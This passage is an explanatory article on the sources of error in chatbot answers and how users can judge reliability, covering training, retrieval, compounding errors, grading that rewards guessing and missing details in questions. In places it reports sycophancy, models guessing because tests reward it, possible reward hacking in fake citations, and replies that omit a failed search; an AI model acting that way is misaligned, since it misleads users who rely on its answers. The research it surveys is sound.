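# Sources of error in language-model answers, and how users can judge when an answer is reliable

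## How a chatbot arrives at an answer, and the ways an answer can be wrong

A language model is a program that produces likely continuations of text. Developers train it on very large amounts of writing and then train it further to answer requests. A chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a product that runs on one or more of these models. People without expert knowledge ask chatbots about symptoms, boilers, tax and tenancy law, and many of them cannot tell from reading an answer whether it is right.

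The models can answer many expert-level questions. With tools, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 such questions across many disciplines, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scores 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. A question about a heating system is easy by comparison, but a model can still get it wrong, for reasons that often have little to do with how hard the question is.

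An error is anything in an answer, or missing from it, that would mislead someone who acts on it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes an Air Canada customer who relied on wrong advice from the airline's chatbot and bought a full-fare ticket to a family funeral. The airline argued before a British Columbia tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and that the customer should have checked the information elsewhere. The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

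### From the question to the reply

When a householder asks a chatbot "why does my boiler keep losing pressure?", much of what determines the answer happened months earlier, when developers gathered text from the web, books, code and documents. In *Lecture 1* of a course on model training, Lambert puts the amount they use at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, where a token is a word or part of one. Training the model to predict the next token produces a base model, which continues text and does little else. In Lambert's example, a base model given the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was" completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then went straight on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona.

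Manuals, installers' blogs and forum threads about boilers are part of that text, so the model can list the usual causes of falling pressure (a leak, a relief valve that lets water out, an expansion vessel that has lost its air) without looking anything up. A model's stored knowledge is what it can state from training alone. Training adjusts the strengths of a very large number of connections rather than filing the documents away as a library would. The model tends to learn facts well when thousands of pages repeat them, but it may not learn the meaning of one fault code on a boiler that sold badly. Its stored knowledge includes nothing written after the developers stopped collecting text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) also points out that the statements in the training text are not marked true or false.

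Further training teaches the base model to reply to requests. Developers first show it sample answers. Then people, or increasingly other models, compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A separate program, the reward model, learns to predict those picks, and developers train the chatbot's model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In mathematics and code, where a computer can check the result, developers can reward correct results directly. After this training, the model answers the boiler question in tidy paragraphs instead of adding a question about radiators. The training can also make answers less accurate, because the reward model predicts approval and people sometimes approve of wrong answers. Lambert lists the known distortions: models become wordy because longer answers score higher, and they drift towards telling users what they want to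 hear. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that tests that give no credit for "I don't know" also push models towards guessing.

When the householder asks a question, the model receives the typed words, the earlier turns of the conversation and some standing instructions from the company. It does not receive details such as the make of the boiler, the damp patch on the ceiling or the fact that somebody bled the radiators on Sunday unless the householder mentions them. Unnecessary details can also make answers worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, notes that irrelevant information in a mathematics problem can significantly reduce accuracy, and that the same input can produce different answers at different times.

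Many chatbots can search the web before they reply. This is a form of retrieval, which means giving the model pages or documents before it answers. The model writes a query, a search engine returns pages, and passages from those pages are added to the model's input along with the question. The boiler answer may then draw on the manufacturer's manual, but it may also draw on the manual for an older version or a page from a shop that sells expansion vessels. Anything the search missed is not added to the input.

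Retrieval still seems to help. OpenAI ran models from August 2025 on three public tests that count false claims in long factual answers. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* shows rates from 0.6% to 5.7% with web access, depending on the model and the test. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* shows rates from 0.8% to 37.7% without it. The two charts cover partly different models, so the gap only roughly indicates how much search helps.

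Most leading models then write out intermediate working, called a "chain of thought", before the reply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until someone grinds it, and sits dry until it drowns. A model that replied at once gave "sugar cube", on the grounds that sugar looks dark in coffee. A model that worked through the lines first considered a pencil and a candle as well as coffee beans, and answered "coffee bean". For the boiler, the working might run from "no puddle anywhere" to "look at the relief valve, which discharges outside". A false assumption near the start, such as the wrong type of heating system, carries through to the end. The amount of working can depend on the subscription. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), Plus and Pro subscribers get a slider to adjust it, while free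 users get a default model.

The chatbot's last step is to write its reply. When a question has a single right answer, the chatbot can give that answer, give a wrong one, or abstain, which means saying "I don't know" or declining to answer instead of guessing. OpenAI compared two of its small models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, was right on 24%, wrong on 75% and abstained on 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, was right on 22%, wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%. The newer model gave nearly as many right answers as the older one, with about a third as many errors.

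The reply can also leave out uncertainty that was present in the model's reasoning. In a diagnosis, for example, the reasoning may go back and forth between the valve and the vessel as the cause, while the reply names only the vessel. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. Of the claims a model makes with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. If a diagnosis is right six times in ten, a well-calibrated reply would give it with 60% confidence.

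### Five kinds of error

People often use "hallucination" for any wrong answer from a chatbot. The word is more useful if it means only a plausible false statement that the model presents as fact. Kalai and colleagues treat hallucinations as a special case of error. An answer without any hallucinations can still lead a householder to ruin a boiler. Errors fall roughly into five kinds: invented, outdated, misreasoned, incomplete, and true in general but wrong for this user.

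Invention is the most publicized kind of error. For *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts examined answers in their own fields. One question concerned "BVI noise", which is helicopter noise caused by blade vortex interaction. The system expanded "BVI" as "boundary value problem" and discussed the wrong type of sound source. The explanation was internally consistent, so a reader from outside the field would have had no reason to doubt it. Even the experts rarely caught invented citation details, and one did so only because the mistake was in the expert's own name.

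Some answers were once correct but are now out of date. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) has separate categories for answers that keep a clinical recommendation after a newer one has replaced it and answers that mix the old and the new. The mixed answers seem more likely to mislead a lay reader, who may check the current part, find it correct and trust the rest.

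Misreasoned answers go wrong between the facts and the conclusion. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a model of 2025, how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. Over ten trials it returned 2 or 3, and two other chatbots of the time went as high as 6 and 7. Everything needed for the right answer, which is 1, was in the question. (Kalai and colleagues file this under hallucination as well, because the answer contradicts the prompt.)

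An omission is an error in which everything the answer states is true but something the user needed is missing. "Top up the system through the filling loop until the gauge reads about 1.5 bar" is sound advice for many boilers. It becomes an error if it leaves out the need to close the valve afterwards, or doesn't mention that a system that needs water every week has a fault that topping up will not fix. The medical study distinguishes minor omissions from the loss of a "critical qualifier", a detail whose absence changes whom the advice applies to, under what conditions, or how strongly.

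The last kind of error is an answer that would be right for somebody else. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a user asked the chatbot Le Chat about a refund for a bus journey, and the reply drew on the rules for flights. It also gave a wrong telephone number for the bus company and said full refunds were available when they were not. The medical study gives each answer a single main label, which keeps the counts simple but hides cases like this one, where an answer contains several kinds of error.

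Distinguishing these errors matters because their remedies differ. A web search can correct an outdated rule or an invented name, but it helps much less when the user's question left out the one detail the answer depends on.

### How mistakes multiply over several steps

Calculation errors are a familiar complaint. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which sorts 18 months of Reddit posts about harms from AI, has a category for wrong financial, statistical and scientific sums. Such sums usually take several steps. To find out whether a new boiler would pay for itself, one reads the yearly gas use off the bills, estimates the share that a new boiler would save, multiplies by the gas price, takes off any extra servicing, and divides the cost of installation by what remains. If a model gets each of the five steps right 95% of the time, it gets all five right with probability

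0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77,

or about 77%. For a step accuracy *p* and *t* steps the figure is *p*<sup>*t*</sup>. Small gains in *p* therefore buy a great deal of length. At 95% per step, the chance of a faultless run falls below one half at step 14; at 99% this happens at step 69, and at 99.9% at step 693.

The calculation holds only if each step succeeds or fails independently of the others, at a constant rate, and the model never corrects a mistake. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) state these assumptions in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, then test how models actually behave. They gave models a list that paired common words with numbers, named one word per turn and asked for the running total, so the task required no outside knowledge or planning. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even the best of them, answering without written working, fell below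 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

Part of the reason was that earlier mistakes made later ones more likely. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the earlier turns, later accuracy dropped further, and making the models larger did not fix this. For such models, simple multiplication therefore overestimates accuracy. Prompting ordinary models to write out their working did not remove the effect, but it disappeared in the "thinking" versions of Qwen3, a family of open models. The developers had trained these versions through rewards to reason before answering, and their accuracy held steady even when every earlier total was wrong. In a separate test, with all the steps in one request, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps while still getting the final sum right at least 80% of the time. Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432, and models that answered directly managed about six at most. By the same formula, GPT-5's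 result corresponds to roughly one error in 10,000 steps.

According to *LEAD* (2026), accuracy still falls quickly over long sequences of simple steps, and the failures often come from carrying out the plan rather than making it. Developers can have a calculator or a short piece of code do the arithmetic, which is then exact provided that the model calls the right tool with the right numbers. Repetition helps when the model has to do the arithmetic itself. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), a model worked through a chain of 196 dependent tool calls to compute MD5, a digital fingerprint that comes out wrong if a single bit is wrong. Running each elementary operation several times and keeping the most common result made the exact arithmetic reliable. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 as a model that questions and verifies its own work.

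Arithmetic is probably the smallest concern for a householder using a current model for a five-step calculation. A calculator will not detect that a gas price is two years old.

### What an average error rate leaves open

Factual errors have also become rarer. OpenAI reports that its August 2026 update of GPT-5.6 Sol had factual error rates roughly 60% lower than the previous default model's on three sets of test prompts, including difficult medical, legal and financial ones. OpenAI chose prompts that models are likely to get wrong, and warns that the rates do not describe everyday use.

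Even an error rate measured in everyday use needs careful reading. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from August 2025, 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were incorrect, and 4.8% of its answers contained at least one major incorrect claim. The average answer contained 7.2 correct claims, or about 7.5 claims in total, which works out to about one incorrect claim for every three answers. If the errors were independent, about 29% of answers would contain at least one, usually a minor one. The share would be lower if the errors were clustered in a few answers.

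The phrase "hallucination rate" can also mislead. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall, defines it as the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model did not get right. A low rate, such as Gemini 4 Carbon's 4%, shows that the model mostly abstains or answers only in part when it lacks the answer. It does not measure how often the model has the answer. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the test, 79%, and a net score of 67, which implies that about 12% of its answers were wrong.

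An average error rate can also hide large differences between chatbots. In October 2026 the Dewey Square Group, working for a nonprofit, asked seven chatbots voters' questions, and 13.9% of the answers on how and when to vote were outdated or inaccurate. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarizes a report by the American broadcaster NPR, Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

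The same thing happens between questions put to a single chatbot. A chatbot might be right 99% of the time on common boiler faults and 59% of the time on rare ones. If 10% of the questions are about rare faults, its overall accuracy is 95%. The householder with the falling gauge does not know whether the boiler's fault is common or rare, and so cannot tell whether the risk of a wrong answer is 1% or 41%.

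## Facts the model did not learn, and why it guesses

Models answer questions about rare boiler faults less reliably than questions about common ones because they learn from text that covers rare faults less often. Thousands of pages explain why boilers lose pressure, and they repeat the same few causes in different words. The meaning of one fault code on a discontinued boiler may appear on a single page. A model could not work out from other boilers that code 47 means a blocked drain rather than a failed fan, because the manufacturer could have numbered the faults in any order.

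Kalai and colleagues compare this to sorting pet photographs. A program given millions of photos labelled "cat" or "dog" can learn to tell the two apart. If the labels were the pets' birthdays instead, even a very advanced program would fail on new photos, because an animal's looks don't show when it was born. Large models rarely misspell because spelling is like telling cats from dogs, but producing fault codes, telephone numbers or the birthdays of little-known people is like working out a pet's birthday from its photo.

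A model often answers a question even when it did not learn the fact. Researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

In September 2025, Kalai, Nachum and Zhang of OpenAI and Vempala of Georgia Tech argued that learning to predict text produces errors on arbitrary facts even if the text contains no mistakes, and that the usual way of grading models then rewards guessing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) revises the argument for *Nature* and adds an experiment.

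### From writing statements to sorting them

The mathematical part concerns the base model, before developers train it to answer requests. It starts from a simpler task, sorting plausible statements into true and false, which the researchers call "Is-It-Valid". Half the statements come from the training text, which the proof assumes to be entirely true, and the other half are false statements picked at random.

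Any language model can do this sorting, because it assigns a probability to every statement. Let *V* be the number of valid statements and *E* the number of plausible errors. The rule is to mark a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/*E*, and as invalid otherwise. The researchers prove that a model that sorts badly must also write badly:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − *V*/*E* − δ.

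The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of the training text that does. Training to predict text pushes δ towards zero, because if δ were far from zero, a simple rescaling of the probabilities would improve the predictions. Calibration here concerns the probabilities the model assigns to text, which can differ from the confidence stated in its answers.

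The factor of two arises because true and false statements each fill half of the pile. Each false statement above the threshold makes up 1/(2*E*) of the pile but at least 1/*E* of what the model writes. True statements below the threshold are half as common in the pile as in the training text. A calibrated model puts as much probability below the threshold as the training text does. At most *V*/*E* of the model's total probability can go to true statements below the threshold, so the rest of the probability there goes to false ones.

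For example, suppose the training text never mentions a certain person's birthday and the model must answer with a date. With no information favoring any date, the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model marks every date as invalid, including the right one. The right date makes up half the pile, so the sorting error is one half. The bound is then 2 × ½ − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The model would write a wrong date 364 times in 365, which is also about 99.7%.

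### The singleton rate

Nobody can easily list the birthdays that are missing from trillions of tokens, but an estimator that goes back to Alan Turing shows how often they will come up. If a fifth of the mentions in a large sample concern people who appear exactly once, then roughly a fifth of further mentions will concern people who have not appeared at all. The singleton rate, *s*, is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the number of training examples, *N*. For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues prove that with at least 99% probability

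error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ,

where *E* is now the number of wrong answers to each question. If 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training text, a base model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. With a billion training examples and perfect calibration the exact figure is 18.9%. With a million it is under 8%, because the correction for sample size is much larger. The researchers also prove that a calibrated method exists whose error rate is close to *s*, so the bound cannot be much higher than it is.

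The singleton rate, the share of facts that appear only once in the training data, is mainly useful for estimating how many facts never appear there. A model could memorize every fact that appears once and still fail on birthdays it never encountered. Country capitals appear many times, so their singleton rate is close to zero. The bound is therefore uninformative for capitals, which models rarely get wrong.

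### Assumptions and objections

The theorem assumes that the training text is free of errors, that each fact is random and independent of the others, that there is one way to write each fact, and that users' questions follow the same distribution as the training text. The researchers expect more errors than the bound implies when the text contains mistakes or the questions differ from it. Errors are probably less frequent when facts are related, because a model could learn the pattern that connects them. For example, a manufacturer may use similar fault codes across a whole range of boilers.

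Other theorists have examined how much these proofs depend on their assumptions. Kalai and Vempala's earlier bound, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), did not include prompts or the option to abstain. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) points out that, besides calibration, this bound needs assumptions about the training data. *Innovation* (2026) adds that without a further assumption about how probable the unseen facts are, the bound no longer guarantees anything once the training text is large enough. In the newer theorem, the sample-size correction shrinks as the text grows, but the theorem still assumes that the facts are random.

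Rarity also fails to explain one of the best-known kinds of invention. People mention books and articles repeatedly, on web pages, in CVs and in other articles, so their singleton rate should be low. Yet models have often made up references. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge the puzzle and suggest that a neural network simply stores titles less reliably than a database would. (Follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns, they report, largely support the link between singletons and hallucinations.)

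Researchers disagree about whether hallucinations are inevitable. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), fundamental limits and flawed data guarantee a baseline rate of hallucination, and grading then raises it. Kalai and colleagues consider hallucinations inevitable only for base models. They point out that a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers would never hallucinate if it output "I don't know" to everything else, though it would be a poor chatbot. A model that answers open-ended questions will probably always make some errors, and the number depends a good deal on how readily it abstains.

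### How grading rewards a guess

Further training could teach a model to abstain when it lacks a fact. But developers compare models largely by accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. On that measure, "I don't know" scores nothing, while a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential tests, including Humanity's Last Exam, and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives some, but under its instructions an unhelpful "I don't know" might score 3 or 4 out of 10, while a fair answer with factual errors might score 5 or 6.

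Their remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers and to state the deduction in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a chosen confidence threshold. A model that is right with probability *c* can expect to score

*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

by answering, which is positive only if *c* is greater than *t*. For *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 preprint misprints it as 2.) At 80% confidence an answer is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, so answering pays. At 60% it is worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. Ordinary grading corresponds to *t* = 0. The same 60% answer is then worth 0.6 points, and any guess with a chance of being right is better than none.

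The effect on a whole test can be large. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 out of 100 questions and has a 30% chance of guessing each of the others correctly.

| On the 40 uncertain questions | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score without penalty | Score with penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model guesses | 72 | 28 | 0 | 72 | −12 |
| The model abstains | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |

Kalai and colleagues observed something similar in a real model. They gave GPT-5-mini the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA without saying how they would score the answers. The model got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. When they told the model that only correct answers earned credit, it declined just 1.5%. Accuracy rose to 21.8%, and errors rose to 76.7%. For every 100 questions, the extra guessing added about 6 right answers and 56 wrong ones.

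The researchers also tested a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered twice, compared its two answers and abstained if they disagreed. This reduced errors in all four, but it also reduced accuracy. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. With a penalty of one point per error, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.28.

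Stating the penalty made the models abstain more often, but with penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four still scored below zero without the safeguard. They would have scored higher by declining every question. A user who adds "answer only if you are sure" therefore can't assume that the remaining answers are reliable.

These experiments show that models guess more when the prompt rewards guessing, but not how much of the guessing in ordinary use comes from past grading. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that the 2025 argument includes both missing knowledge and incentives as causes, without an experiment to separate them. Its design compares questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to answer both kinds, but the honest reply to each is different.

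*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes a practical limit to what new scoring rules can do. They would change which models developers release, because test scores influence that choice, but they would change the training itself only where developers also train on the test.

### A "can't answer" default inside the model

Developers train models to abstain when they don't know an answer. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes part of how this works in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers identified internal signals that correspond to concepts, then strengthened or suppressed them. They found a circuit that is on by default and leads the model to reply that it lacks enough information. A question about the basketball player Michael Jordan activates a "known entity" signal, which suppresses this circuit and lets the model answer. When the researchers asked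 about an unfamiliar name, "Michael Batkin", the circuit stayed on and the model declined to name a sport.

The researchers then artificially switched on the "known answer" signal while still asking about Batkin. The model quite consistently answered that Batkin plays chess. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because changing the signal changed the answer.

The same thing can happen without interference when the model recognizes a name but has learned little else about it. Claude 3.5 Haiku credited Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, with a famous paper he did not write. It declined to name a paper by a less famous researcher. A model might make the same mistake when asked about an obscure fault code on a famous make of boiler, because it would recognize the make without knowing the code.

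Anthropic cautions that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts. The study also covers one older model, and newer ones may work differently. Still, the findings suggest why a chatbot that readily says it doesn't know about an unfamiliar company may invent a detail about a well-known name.

### Facts that changed after training

An outdated fact is a different problem, because the model may have learned it very well. Suppose a government raises its grant for heat pumps after the developers have stopped collecting text, and thousands of the collected pages give the old amount. The grant is familiar to the model, so the "can't answer" default would probably not stop the reply, and the model might be highly confident in the old figure. The singleton rate does not capture this error, because the theorem treats the training text as true.

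A web search can correct the outdated answer if the model runs the search, finds a page with the new amount and uses that amount in its reply. The model may have no sign that the grant has changed, so when asking about a price, a law or a product, it helps to request a search and the date of the page. If the search fails, a chatbot may still answer from stored knowledge. OpenAI tests for this by giving models a task that normally needs a search while the search tool is unavailable, then counting how often the final reply doesn't mention the problem. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report released with the model, GPT-5.6 Sol left out the problem ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra at the highest reasoning setting.

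A model also needs some stored knowledge to know what to search for. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) gives the example of a question about "MCP", short for Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software. A model that takes the letters to mean "Multi Client Persistence" will search for the wrong thing. Kalai and colleagues point out that if a search finds nothing conclusive, grading only on accuracy still favours a guess.

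### Measuring knowledge and guessing separately

AA-Omniscience tests what models can recall in fields such as health, law, business and software engineering. The first version, of November 2025, had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. All but three of the models tested at the time were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one, and the best net scores were only slightly above zero. The current version, v1.1, leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Artificial Analysis reports three figures for each model:

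- accuracy = right ÷ all questions
- net score = 100 × (right − wrong) ÷ all questions
- hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + declined)

Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79 questions in 100 right, gets about 12 wrong, and declines or only partly answers the other 9. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the 21 questions it does not get right, which is 12 ÷ 21, or roughly 57%, compared with 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

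Fable 5.2 answered most of these hard questions correctly, and of its answers that were clearly right or wrong, 87% were right. When it didn't have the right answer, it gave a wrong one more than half the time. Gemini 4 Carbon rarely gave a wrong answer when it lacked the right one, and it got at most 4% of all the questions wrong.

A model can have a low hallucination rate without having learned much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. Kalai and colleagues explain that a model that has learned no Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, while one that has learned a little must judge whether it has learned enough to answer. A low rate also does not make a model's answers trustworthy. A model that got 5% of questions right and had a hallucination rate of 8% would get 7.6% wrong, so most of its definite answers would be false.

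Which model serves a user better depends on how much harm an error would do. An imaginary model with Gemini 4 Carbon's 4% rate and 50% accuracy would get 2 questions in 100 wrong, for a net score of 48, well below Fable 5.2's 67. The net score deducts one point per error, so answering is worthwhile whenever confidence is above 50%. If the deduction were three points, the imaginary model would score 44 and Fable 5.2 about 43. A user who wants the likely name of a part and can check it against the label gains more from the model that answers more often, but a model that declines is safer for someone about to act on a dose or a legal deadline without checking.

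Other tests calculate the hallucination rate differently. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* appears to define it as wrong answers as a share of all questions. ChatGPT's default model of October 2025 answered 44% of SimpleQA questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 52%. With Artificial Analysis' formula, the same results would give a rate of 52 ÷ 56, or about 93%.

OpenAI also tests models on prompts that resemble everyday use. AIgazine reports that the share of responses with at least one major error rose from 7.3% for GPT-5 Thinking to 8.8% for GPT-5.1 Thinking, then fell to 5.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking.

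A harder test uses conversations in which ChatGPT users had flagged a factual error. OpenAI removes identifying details, has a newer model respond, and checks whether the response contains any error and whether it repeats the reported one. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 Instant made fewer inaccurate claims in such conversations, according to AI Tools Verified's *OpenAI updates GPT‑5.5 Instant with fewer hallucinations and new controls* (2026). In September OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged ones. The gains were largest at the settings with the least reasoning, which matters to people who want quick answers.

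Error rates on these conversations are much higher than in ordinary use because earlier models had already failed on them. The selection may also make newer models look more accurate than they are, since their typical mistakes are not yet in the set. Users can flag only the errors they notice, so the test would miss a wrong fault code that nobody questioned.

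## Details missing from the user's question

A model that has learned every common cause of falling boiler pressure can still name the wrong one, and learning more about boilers would not help, because the right answer depends on facts about the householder's boiler that the householder didn't mention.

Users can cause this kind of error by leaving a detail out of their question, using an ambiguous word, assuming something false, or hinting at the answer they hope for.

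### Omitted details

In July 2026, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues typed "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning" into ChatGPT (*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, 2026). The reply recommended sips of water and bland food, then listed signs that call for urgent care. It asked questions only at the end, including one about major medical conditions. Someone with diabetes who had skipped an insulin injection might have closed the chat before reaching that question. Vomiting in that person can be a sign of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood, and spending a day resting and eating bland food could be dangerous.

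The researchers also tested three models, chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, on four cases written by physicians. In 9 of the 12 first replies, the model gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions.

Models often answer a question even when it is obviously missing a detail. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, put 142 factual questions to five open models in two forms, one complete and one with the subject removed. A question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" In about a third of cases, the models asked for the missing subject or declined to answer. They answered the rest, and 52% of those answers were wrong, compared with 39% for the complete questions. Only 5.7% of the answers mentioned the missing subject or stated an assumption. The models were run with little or no reasoning and told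 to answer concisely, which may have made them less likely to ask.

Stronger models handle missing details better, though how much better depends on who is judging. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations. Claude Opus 4.8 still gave a confident answer in 8% of cases, Grok 4.3 in 21%, GPT-5.5 in 30% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 33%, according to judge models from the other companies. Clinicians were mostly stricter. Two of them independently reviewed a sample of 50 replies, and one judged 30% overconfident and the other 48%. The deletions were crude, as many cut a word in half and some left a question that a model could still reasonably answer. The four models answered 92% to 96% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, so they did not lack medical knowledge in general.

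*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) suggests that this happens because a model works from the symptoms it is given, and its confidence doesn't drop when others go unmentioned. A clinician would ask about those missing symptoms. A better reply to the vomiting message would start with the one or two questions whose answers are most likely to change the advice. If a question would be a nuisance, the reply can include the assumption instead ("this applies if you don't have diabetes").

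Users can't supply some missing details. A patient, for example, can describe a pain more fully but can't give the results of a blood test that nobody has done. *MedClarify* (2026) tested Llama-3.3-70B, an older open model, by hiding one kind of information at a time. Hiding the symptoms lowered its diagnostic accuracy by 7.2 percentage points, while hiding the laboratory results lowered it by 19.8.

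### Words with more than one meaning

One of Hua's scripted patients, a 60-year-old man with stomach pain, wrote that he was going to "drink and sleep", meaning alcohol. The OpenAI model's reply treated the drink as water and called small sips a good idea. When the same model was also instructed to look out for unsafe plans, its reply advised him against drinking alcohol.

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) sort ambiguous questions by what is unclear, such as the time ("Who was the president?"), the place, or which of several films or people the user means. Place matters a great deal in practical questions. For example, the notice a landlord must give differs between countries and sometimes within them.

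Su and Cardie gave ten models 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models recognized 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked the questions themselves, the models nearly always answered directly, and even those that asked for clarification most often did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. Supplying relevant Wikipedia passages made the answers more accurate, but the models asked for clarification even less often. A chatbot that searches the web might therefore find a page on tenancy law and answer for the wrong country. The study tested old models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer ones probably ask more often.

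Ambiguity also affects measurements of models' accuracy. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, classified between 16% and just over half of the questions in each of several widely used test sets as underspecified. When the researchers added the missing details to those questions and kept the answers the same, the models consistently scored higher.

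A good reply to an ambiguous question makes clear which meaning it is based on. If only two meanings are likely, it can cover each in a sentence.

### False premises

People often include their own diagnosis in a question. Another of Hua's patients opened with "leg sore maybe pulled it". All three models began with advice for a strained muscle, such as rest, ice and painkillers, before asking anything about blood clots. The patient later mentioned taking hormonal contraception and that one calf had swollen after a long journey, both of which make a clot more likely. The patient also planned to massage the leg, which could have been harmful.

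Once the swelling was mentioned, all three models identified the danger. They also corrected risky plans, such as sleeping through possible ketoacidosis, in 8 of 9 cases without special instructions. In these few cases, the models challenged a plainly dangerous premise but accepted one that sounded harmless. A better first reply would treat the pulled muscle as one possibility and say what would count against it, starting with swelling in one leg.

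### Wording that hints at the answer

A user who asks about a symptom and adds "It's probably nothing, right?" reveals which answer they would prefer without giving any more facts about the symptom. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy, and training on human approval encourages it.

Hua and colleagues cite a 2026 test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, by Ramaswamy and colleagues. In borderline cases, the service's advice on how urgently to seek care shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when the message said that family or friends had played down the symptoms. The effect was large but imprecisely estimated, with an odds ratio of 11.7 and a 95% confidence interval from 3.7 to 36.6. If the advice would otherwise shift in 5% of such cases, an odds ratio of 11.7 would raise that to about 38%, with an interval from 16% to 66%.

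Some of this shift may not be sycophancy, because a relative who has seen the patient may be right that the pain is mild. The remark also comes from a third person, and a model might respond differently to the user's own hopes. The result covers one product and one kind of decision, so it doesn't give a general rate of sycophancy for current chatbots.

Other remarks users make about themselves seem to matter less. Sadi and colleagues found that the five models they tested kept their safety warnings when the user claimed to be a physician or a pharmacology researcher. If a user describes symptoms and adds "It's probably nothing, right?", a good reply would give the same advice as it would for the symptoms alone, and explain what would have to be true for the symptoms to be nothing serious.

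### What happened when people described the problem

The strongest evidence on how well lay users do comes from a randomized trial led by the University of Oxford and published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes how 1,298 people in the UK worked from ten medical scenarios written by doctors. One involved a young man with a severe headache after a night out, and another involved a new mother who was constantly breathless and exhausted. Participants had to say what the condition might be and what to do about it, from treating it at home to calling an ambulance.

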